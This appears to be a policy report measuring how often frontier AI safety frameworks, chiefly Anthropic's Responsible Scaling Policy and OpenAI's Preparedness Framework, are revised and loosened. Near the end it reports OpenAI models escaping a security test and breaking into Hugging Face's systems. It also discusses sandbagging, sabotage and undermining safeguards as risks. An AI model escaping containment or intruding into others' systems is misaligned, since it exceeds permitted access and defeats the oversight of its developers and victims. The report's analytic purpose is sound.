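# How often voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks are revised, compared with laws, regulations and technical standards

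## What counts as a revision and how revision rates are measured

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from those models. The frameworks mostly cover help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each developer writes its own framework and can revise it.

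Anthropic published the first voluntary frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, four days before the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at the start and four joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the signatories committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below the thresholds.

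Nine more developers then published frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the twelve frameworks and dates the first versions of seven of these nine to February 2025, the month of the French summit. The other eight signatories had produced nothing comparable by late 2025. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

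Most frameworks centre on conditional commitments, in which the developer names a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability in a model) and states which safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold are filters that block dangerous requests, continual attempts to break those filters, and security controls. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It will not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical on 1 September 2026, in *Path to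 Astra*, because of the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and a provision for updating the framework in all twelve. If a developer uses such an update to raise a threshold slightly, the same model with the same test results may no longer trigger any of the framework's requirements.

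### The dispute

Revisions are worth counting because people disagree about lock-in, where an early design persists because it has become difficult to change, even when a better one is known. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general form of these "if-then commitments", argued that voluntary adoption could produce prototypes for later regulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the frameworks have since informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. Some people fear that legislators will copy early guesses about thresholds and testing into law, and that these will stay there after better ones are known. Others reply that the frameworks change often. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", and Anthropic (2026) attributed the third version to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.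 A third group agrees that the frameworks change constantly and concludes that they bind nobody. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists unilateral revision among the weaknesses of voluntary commitments, and adds that when one laboratory relaxes its standards, the market pushes the others to follow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also finds that the frameworks "have weak teeth", but it criticizes their lack of numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers rather than their revision.

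A company may rewrite its own safety framework every few months while a statute that borrowed from an early version stays the same. The natural comparison for company revision rates is therefore with the revision rates of codified instruments, meaning statutes, government regulations and formal technical standards. People can change these only through a set procedure that involves others besides the party being governed.

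Voluntary frameworks differ from codified instruments in who has to agree to a change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up. A legislature changes a statute by passing another one. A government department or agency changes a regulation under powers granted by statute, usually after publishing a draft for comment. A committee of a standards body drafts and votes on changes to a technical standard, and its members may include the companies that will use the standard as well as their competitors and customers. A law that requires a company to have a framework is therefore a codified instrument, but the framework the company writes to comply with it is not.

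### What counts as one revision

A labelled version is a text that the developer issues under its own version number or date, and each labelled version after the first counts as a revision. A developer with four labelled versions has therefore made three revisions. Counting revisions also requires several rules because the record is untidy.

Developers sometimes replace the file at a web address with a changed one without changing the version number. Zhu found nine of these same-label re-uploads. In one, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. In another, which an archive captured in March 2025, Meta cut a few words from its statement of scope, so that the framework still covered models that exceed the existing frontier but no longer covered those that only match it. Meta also changed the condition under which it would withhold a model. Zhu classes only Meta's changes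 as material. The count excludes same-label re-uploads because most of them are proofreading and an outsider can often date them only by when an archive saved the page. A count of labelled versions is therefore a minimum, and it omits Meta's material changes.

Each labelled version counts once, whatever its size. On its page of past versions, Anthropic describes version 2.2, of May 2025, as "amending a footnote" and version 3.0, of February 2026, as "a comprehensive rewrite", and each counts as one. Version numbers are not a reliable guide to the size of a change or to how many versions exist, because each developer chooses its own numbering. OpenAI went from "Beta" straight to "Version 2", and the first text that Meta made public was already 1.1, so inferring the count from the numbers would include versions that were never published.

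If a company renames its standing policy, as Meta and xAI both have, the change counts as a revision, and the policy's age is still measured from its first version. Translations and companion documents do not count, including the separate compliance framework that Anthropic keeps for legal purposes and revises on its own schedule.

Drafts are harder to classify, but this report counts them as versions if they were published. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, a second draft ten days later and a final text on 20 August. Zhu also counts the drafts, which gives xAI four revisions up to June 2026. Counting from the final text gives two. One argument for excluding the drafts is that a draft bill does not count as a law. But for six months the drafts were all xAI had published to meet its Seoul commitment, and OpenAI rated models under its "Beta" framework for more than a year. Where excluding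 drafts would change a conclusion, the report also gives the lower figure.

A revision's date is its effective date if the developer states one, and otherwise its publication date. The choice rarely matters for frameworks, because the two dates are usually close. Anthropic's rule, for example, is to publish a new text on or before its effective date. The gap can be longer for laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was enacted in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, and other laws take longer. Using effective dates for both frameworks and laws avoids counting a legal change before anyone has to obey it.

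An announced rewrite counts as a revision only once the new text is published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported one in August, but the report alone does not add to OpenAI's total. A new "last updated" date on a web page is not evidence of a revision either. Anthropic's policy page is dated 2 December 2026, but the current version on it is still 3.4, in effect since 8 July.

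### The rate

The revision rate is

r = k / T

where k is the number of revisions after the first version and T is the number of years since the first version came out. T runs to the present, here 5 December 2026, and not to the latest revision.

The measured rate depends heavily on when the measurement period ends. A company might publish a framework, revise it twice over the next year, and then leave it alone for three years. If the period ends at the second revision, the rate is 2/1, or two a year. If it runs to the present, the rate is 2/4, or one every two years. Leaving out the three years without revisions makes the rate too high, because they are evidence that the company revises less often. Statisticians call such a gap censored, because it has begun but nobody knows yet when it will end.

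The choice of end date matters most for documents that have never been revised. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA each have a single labelled version in Zhu's list. If the measurement period ends at the last revision, these documents have no revision rate, and any average covers only the companies that revise. If the period runs to the date of measurement, their rate is zero. The same applies to an old statute that the legislature has never amended.

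With so few revisions, the rate is also imprecise. If revisions arrived at random around a steady average, one revision in two years would give r = 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 2.8 a year. No revisions in two years would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8. Revisions probably do not arrive at random, though. They may bunch together when a model approaches a threshold or a new law comes into force, which would make the real uncertainty wider. A difference between one developer at 0.5 and another at 1 therefore means very little, but a difference between several revisions a year and one in a decade is more meaningful.

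### What the count misses

The number of versions a company issues can be a poor measure of how much its framework has changed. Suppose two companies each publish a framework with 40 commitments. Over the next two years, Company A issues five new versions that change only spelling, links and formatting, while Company B issues one that rewrites 30 of the commitments. A's revision rate is 2.5 a year, five times B's rate of 0.5, yet only B's employees would get most of the policy wrong if they kept following the original.

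The revision rate also cannot resolve the disagreement over whether frequent revision shows adaptability or a lack of binding force, because a company that learns quickly and a company that drops its promises when they become burdensome would both revise often. Distinguishing between them requires at least three further measures.

One measure is the share of commitments changed, which is zero for A and 75% for B. A commitment here is a statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change counts only if it is material, meaning that it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who is responsible, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a given result. Changing "we will test" to "we may test" is material, but renumbering the paragraph is not. To calculate the share, Zhu matches each commitment in the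 earlier text to its counterpart in the later one. Some of the coding rules are conventions. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the rule, so dropping an item is material, but treats a list that follows "for example" as illustration. The share also depends on whether a coder splits one long commitment into three or leaves it whole. New commitments need a separate count because they have no earlier counterpart, and including them could push the share above 100%.

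Changes also differ in direction. For example, 24 of B's 30 changes might loosen a commitment and six tighten one. A weakening is a material change that loosens or removes a commitment, or moves it to a companion or non-binding text. If a commitment becomes looser in one respect and tighter in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it, which tilts the total somewhat towards weakening. Direction describes obligation rather than safety, so a company that abandons a useless test has weakened a commitment but may have put no one at greater risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and point out that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

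The last aspect is notice, meaning when outsiders learn of a change and how much they learn. At Seoul the companies said that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised public updates with reasons, but they did not promise advance notice. Under Anthropic's rule, the public may first see a new text on the day it takes effect, whereas legislatures and standards committees normally show a draft before they adopt it. Developers also differ in how much detail they give. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every difference between two versions, and it does so for most but not all of its revisions. Other developers list the changes or describe them in a blog post, except xAI, which has published no account. A developer's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that its own account does not identify. If B's changelog identified 12 of its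 30 material changes, the rate would be 18 out of 30, or 60%.

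## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published nine labelled versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. That is eight revisions in 3.2 years, or about 2.5 a year. The dates and most of the reasons in the table come from the changelog that Anthropic appends to the policy.

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It built ASL-3 mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports, Anthropic's published assessments of the dangers from its current models.

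| Version | In effect from | Days since previous version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | An argument for each model in place of fixed tests; test interval raised from three months to six; first threshold for AI research | A year's experience had shown a need for flexibility |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which capabilities call for more than ASL-3 |
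| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | The threats behind ASL-3 do not warrant protection against them |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite; company plans separated from recommendations for the industry | One company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold redefined; freedom to pause stated | Readers had found the wording unclear |
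| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over external review | None given |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold redefined again; rules for Risk Reports changed | The threshold was hard to define; some risk information was too sensitive for all staff |

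Anthropic made the first four revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy over 889 days and the next four over 134. On the day before version 3.0 took effect, the policy had averaged 1.2 revisions a year, about half the average as of 5 December 2026. On that date Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current, 150 days after its release. That gap is not unusual, since three of the earlier intervals between revisions were longer.

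Much of the work after version 3.0 went into fixing that version. Readers told Anthropic that two passages were unclear, and it reworded them in version 3.1. In versions 3.2 and 3.4 it adjusted the rules for Risk Reports, which were only a few months old. Something similar happened after version 2.0, when Anthropic made two smaller revisions in seven months and then none for the next nine months. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that one large rewrite can add several revisions to the count.

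### Version 2.0 and the end of fixed tests

In the first version, Anthropic specified its tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Version 2.0 replaced them with an affirmative case, an argument from all available evidence that a model is far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic explained that a fixed test can miss a new risk or indicate danger too early. Its best tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

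An affirmative case can include evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the policy, but outsiders will find it harder to check. Anyone who sees a model's score can tell whether it met a requirement to stay below 50% on a named test, but the company largely judges for itself whether an argument is convincing. The change also let Anthropic swap one test for another without revising the policy, which might have been necessary before.

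Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between tests. Anthropic had to make a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of improvements to a model that had finished its main training. The time limit had been three months. Anthropic had found that that limit led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

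It had also just missed that limit. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late. It listed three other lapses:

- It had replaced some placeholder test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
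- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. It deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, and a deadline that leads to rushed tests is worth changing. But for three of the four lapses, its remedy included loosening or clarifying the rule, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the rule was at fault rather than the company's planning.

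Version 2.0's other changes loosened some commitments and strengthened others. If a model could copy itself and survive without human help, the policy now called for further testing rather than automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect models under ASL-2, the set of safeguards below ASL-3, against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on an existing one's answers. But it introduced internal reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, gave the officer responsible for the policy more duties, and arranged for outside experts to comment on its assessments.

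### The insider exclusion in version 2.2

Anthropic called both of its 2025 revisions minor. In version 2.1, it set a new threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced in the shorter summary on its website.

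Version 2.2 changed a footnote to narrow the range of attackers the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Before the change, the standard did not cover highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. After it, the standard did not cover any state-compromised insiders, or sophisticated insiders in general.

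Anthropic defended the exclusion by arguing that the threats ASL-3 addresses did not depend mainly on theft of a model's weights. The main weapons threat was that large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic said this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft, and that few employees could have stolen the weights anyway. It said the threat from automated AI research came mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company.

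According to Anthropic, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the same month in which version 2.2 took effect, so the exclusion preceded them by at most 17 days. Anthropic therefore narrowed a security requirement just before it had to meet it. A company that expected to fail the old requirement would also have had a reason to narrow it, though Anthropic's argument may well be right despite the timing.

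### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise that, whatever its competitors did, the company would not train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer made this commitment unconditionally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as the end of a pledge to pause.

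In its announcement, Anthropic attributed the decision to problems that had built up over two and a half years. One was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

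Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act. But governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic found the political climate hostile to regulation. It also expected that a single company could not implement the next safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, whose highest security level for model weights is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considered this level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

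Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and stated that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry can differ considerably. In version 3.4, one threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share recommendations with policymakers. It recommends that every developer make a strong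 argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. That would probably require security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels.

Anthropic kept some promises to delay in version 3.0, but they depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, the case that most concerned Anthropic when it wrote that version.

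In exchange, version 3.0 introduced more reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds, and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress against these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse.

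The Roadmap affects the count of revisions because Anthropic can change it without issuing a new version of the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one such change in autumn 2026, after version 3.4, when the policy itself was not revised. The company had aimed to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its public bounty programme could collectively. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

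### The smaller revisions of 2026

In version 3.1, Anthropic redefined the research threshold and stated that it may pause development or deployment even where none of its promises about competitors applies. Anthropic said this was already true under version 3.0. The statement adds no obligation, but it clarifies that the promises are not a complete list of the circumstances in which Anthropic would stop.

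Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and required Anthropic to get the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules on when Anthropic must analyse a single model between Risk Reports. Under the current rules, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

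Version 3.4 again loosened the policy in some ways and strengthened it in others. Anthropic had promised to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Each report may also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add very recent events at short notice. Anthropic also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version, which it was already doing.

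### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's changelog records more changes to the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research than to any other part of the policy. The threshold matters because such systems could speed up their own improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement, and bring on the other dangers faster than a developer can prepare for them.

The first version of the policy had no separate threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic added one in version 2.0 and split it into two in version 2.1. The lower threshold was full automation of entry-level research work, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate at which AI systems improve.

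The lower, entry-level threshold soon became difficult to apply. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and removed the threshold but kept part of its purpose. Anthropic now has to cover sabotage in its Risk Reports whether or not a model has reached the research threshold.

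Under version 3.4, a model reaches the remaining threshold if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic has twice had to clarify the test for acceleration.

In version 3.0 the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, which differ because doubling the amount of research does not necessarily double progress. In version 3.1 Anthropic specified that the test refers to the pace of improvement in capabilities.

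To illustrate the difference, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Progress at twice the normal rate would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year rather than 18-fold.

Version 3.4 defined "normal." To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without them for at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would therefore lead to further acceleration.

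This leaves out cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But it would be no faster than before the shortage, so the threshold in version 3.4 would not be met. Anthropic excludes these cases because progress might well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. However, the pace could jump once the shortage ended, and by then the tools would already be in use.

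In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet. It may have meant this from the beginning, and its admission that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" fits that explanation. But the choice affects when Anthropic's commitments apply. A model that meets this threshold counts as "highly capable", which is the condition for Anthropic's promises to delay. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on such a model if the report has significant redactions.

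### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it warned investors that its own technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In an amended filing on 2 November, it disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Hunt's *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (2026). The company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still assessing the data.

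A longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), translates the passage. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next models. It also acknowledged that it had been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its own research, and could be again. This is a serious problem for a threshold that depends on the company measuring its own speed. Version 3.4 makes the timing even harder to judge, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting progress to double, before observing it.

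A prospectus is unusual evidence, because a company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of and a commercial reason to suggest that its technology is about to become far more powerful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and reports Anthropic's claim that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore expects to depend on reaching the threshold, and it also decides when a model has reached it.

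In the amended filing, Anthropic added that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision. It was considering updates to the policy to keep people in control of that work. Hunt notes that it gave no date for these updates.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by 19 November. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic took both steps under version 3.4, which allows it to pause whenever it chooses.

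### How Anthropic amends the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any update, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the update no later than its effective date, record the differences in the changelog, and keep the current version on its website.

The Trust has less power over changes to the policy than over some other decisions under it. Anthropic only has to consult the Trust about a change to the policy, but it needs the Trust's approval to choose external reviewers. It also needs approval from both the Trust and the board for a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The Trust does have indirect influence, because it will be able to appoint a majority of the board, according to a news report collected in *Anthropic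 S-1* (Tsai, 2026). On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Some changes in how the policy works don't have to go through the board, because the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies. Anthropic clarified the wording of the research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4. Otherwise, the officer might have had to settle the same ambiguities case by case, without a new version of the policy. Publishing the clarifications raised Anthropic's revision rate but also let outsiders see them.

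The procedure includes no public draft, comment period or minimum delay before an approved change takes effect. Anthropic could therefore redefine the research threshold on the day a model was about to reach it, if the board agreed and the company published the new text.

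## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework only once. OpenAI (2023) published the first version, the "Beta", on 18 December 2023 and called it "a living document". Version 2 followed 484 days later, on 15 April 2025, and was still in force 599 days after that, on 5 December 2026. OpenAI had announced a rewrite in August but had not published version 3. One revision in just under three years is 0.34 a year, about a seventh of Anthropic's rate.

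On paper, OpenAI can revise its framework more easily than Anthropic can, so the amendment procedure does not explain the difference in how often the two companies make revisions. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members and can act without its advice. The board can reverse the decision, but its approval is not needed beforehand, whereas Anthropic must wait for a board vote.

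OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. A review that changes nothing would fulfill that promise, and version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish the result.

### What changed in version 2

In the Beta, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2025) said in February it was preparing a revision based on testing, expert feedback and new research. Version 2 came out two months later and included five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

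OpenAI then sorted the old categories by these criteria:

| Risk in the Beta | Place in version 2 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | – |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | – |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Nobody can study them fully without classified information, and the materials are hard to get |
| Autonomy: AI that improves itself | Tracked | Abilities could grow too fast to follow, perhaps irreversibly |
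| Autonomy: long tasks without supervision; self-copying | Research categories | Accounts of how the harm would happen are not mature enough |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | It does not meet the criteria, and many of the problems need solutions across society |

The revised framework introduced research categories, which cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to study these abilities and develop tests for them. The categories include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and undermining safeguards. Research categories have no High or Critical levels, so no fixed level of ability in one requires OpenAI to delay a model's release.

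Since version 2 replaced the Beta, a model's persuasive ability can no longer keep it from release. OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly by investigating influence operations and through its usage policies, which ban political campaigning and lobbying.

OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they had played no part in how it ran the framework. This is surprising, because under the Beta it would release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower when capability tests were repeated with safeguards in place. OpenAI now considers that approach flawed. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on such a test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. In version 2, High and Critical instead describe what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

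OpenAI's revised framework removed a fixed limit on test results, but both versions allowed OpenAI to release a model that was dangerous without safeguards and harmless with them. The change was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium risk.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised OpenAI for not replacing that ceiling, but thought the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) inside the company. The sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

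In version 2, OpenAI said it left this open because its models had not yet been capable enough to need such safeguards, many of the techniques required further research, and it wanted to fit the safeguards to each risk. It planned to choose safeguards for each release and set a pass mark for each one. These were fair reasons in April 2025, but this approach lets OpenAI change the pass mark without revising the framework.

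### The rival-release clause

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to change its requirements in response to a competitor. If another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for the same category of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may make the adjustment only if it:

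- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI mentioned only a rival's release of a model as the trigger, but the clause also covers a model that a rival has developed and not released.

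OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose a competitor releases a model that will guide anyone through making a known pathogen. Would-be attackers could use that model, so strict filters on OpenAI's model would prevent few attacks but still get in the way of biology students.

The clause's weakness is that two of its conditions get easier to meet as the rival gets more careless. The more dangerous the rival's model already is, the less OpenAI's model adds to the overall risk. And if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The third condition, public acknowledgement, is the easiest for outsiders to check. But under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's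 release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision, without OpenAI using the clause or publicly acknowledging the change.

Ten months later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic made its own promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had to issue a new version to make that change, while OpenAI can now respond to a competitor without issuing one.

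### Astra and the announced rewrite

When OpenAI published version 2, it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before it had one. If a model did reach that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, since its security requirements and examples of safeguards are for the High level.

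On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

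OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited Astra's results and an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and planned to involve outside organisations, but gave no date for a new version. OpenAI and the *Financial Times* also disagreed about who was working on the framework. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

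In the same announcement, OpenAI described new rules that it was already applying to its research:

- Programs that run model-written code need stronger isolation, and a single failure should not be enough to give a model access to the internet.
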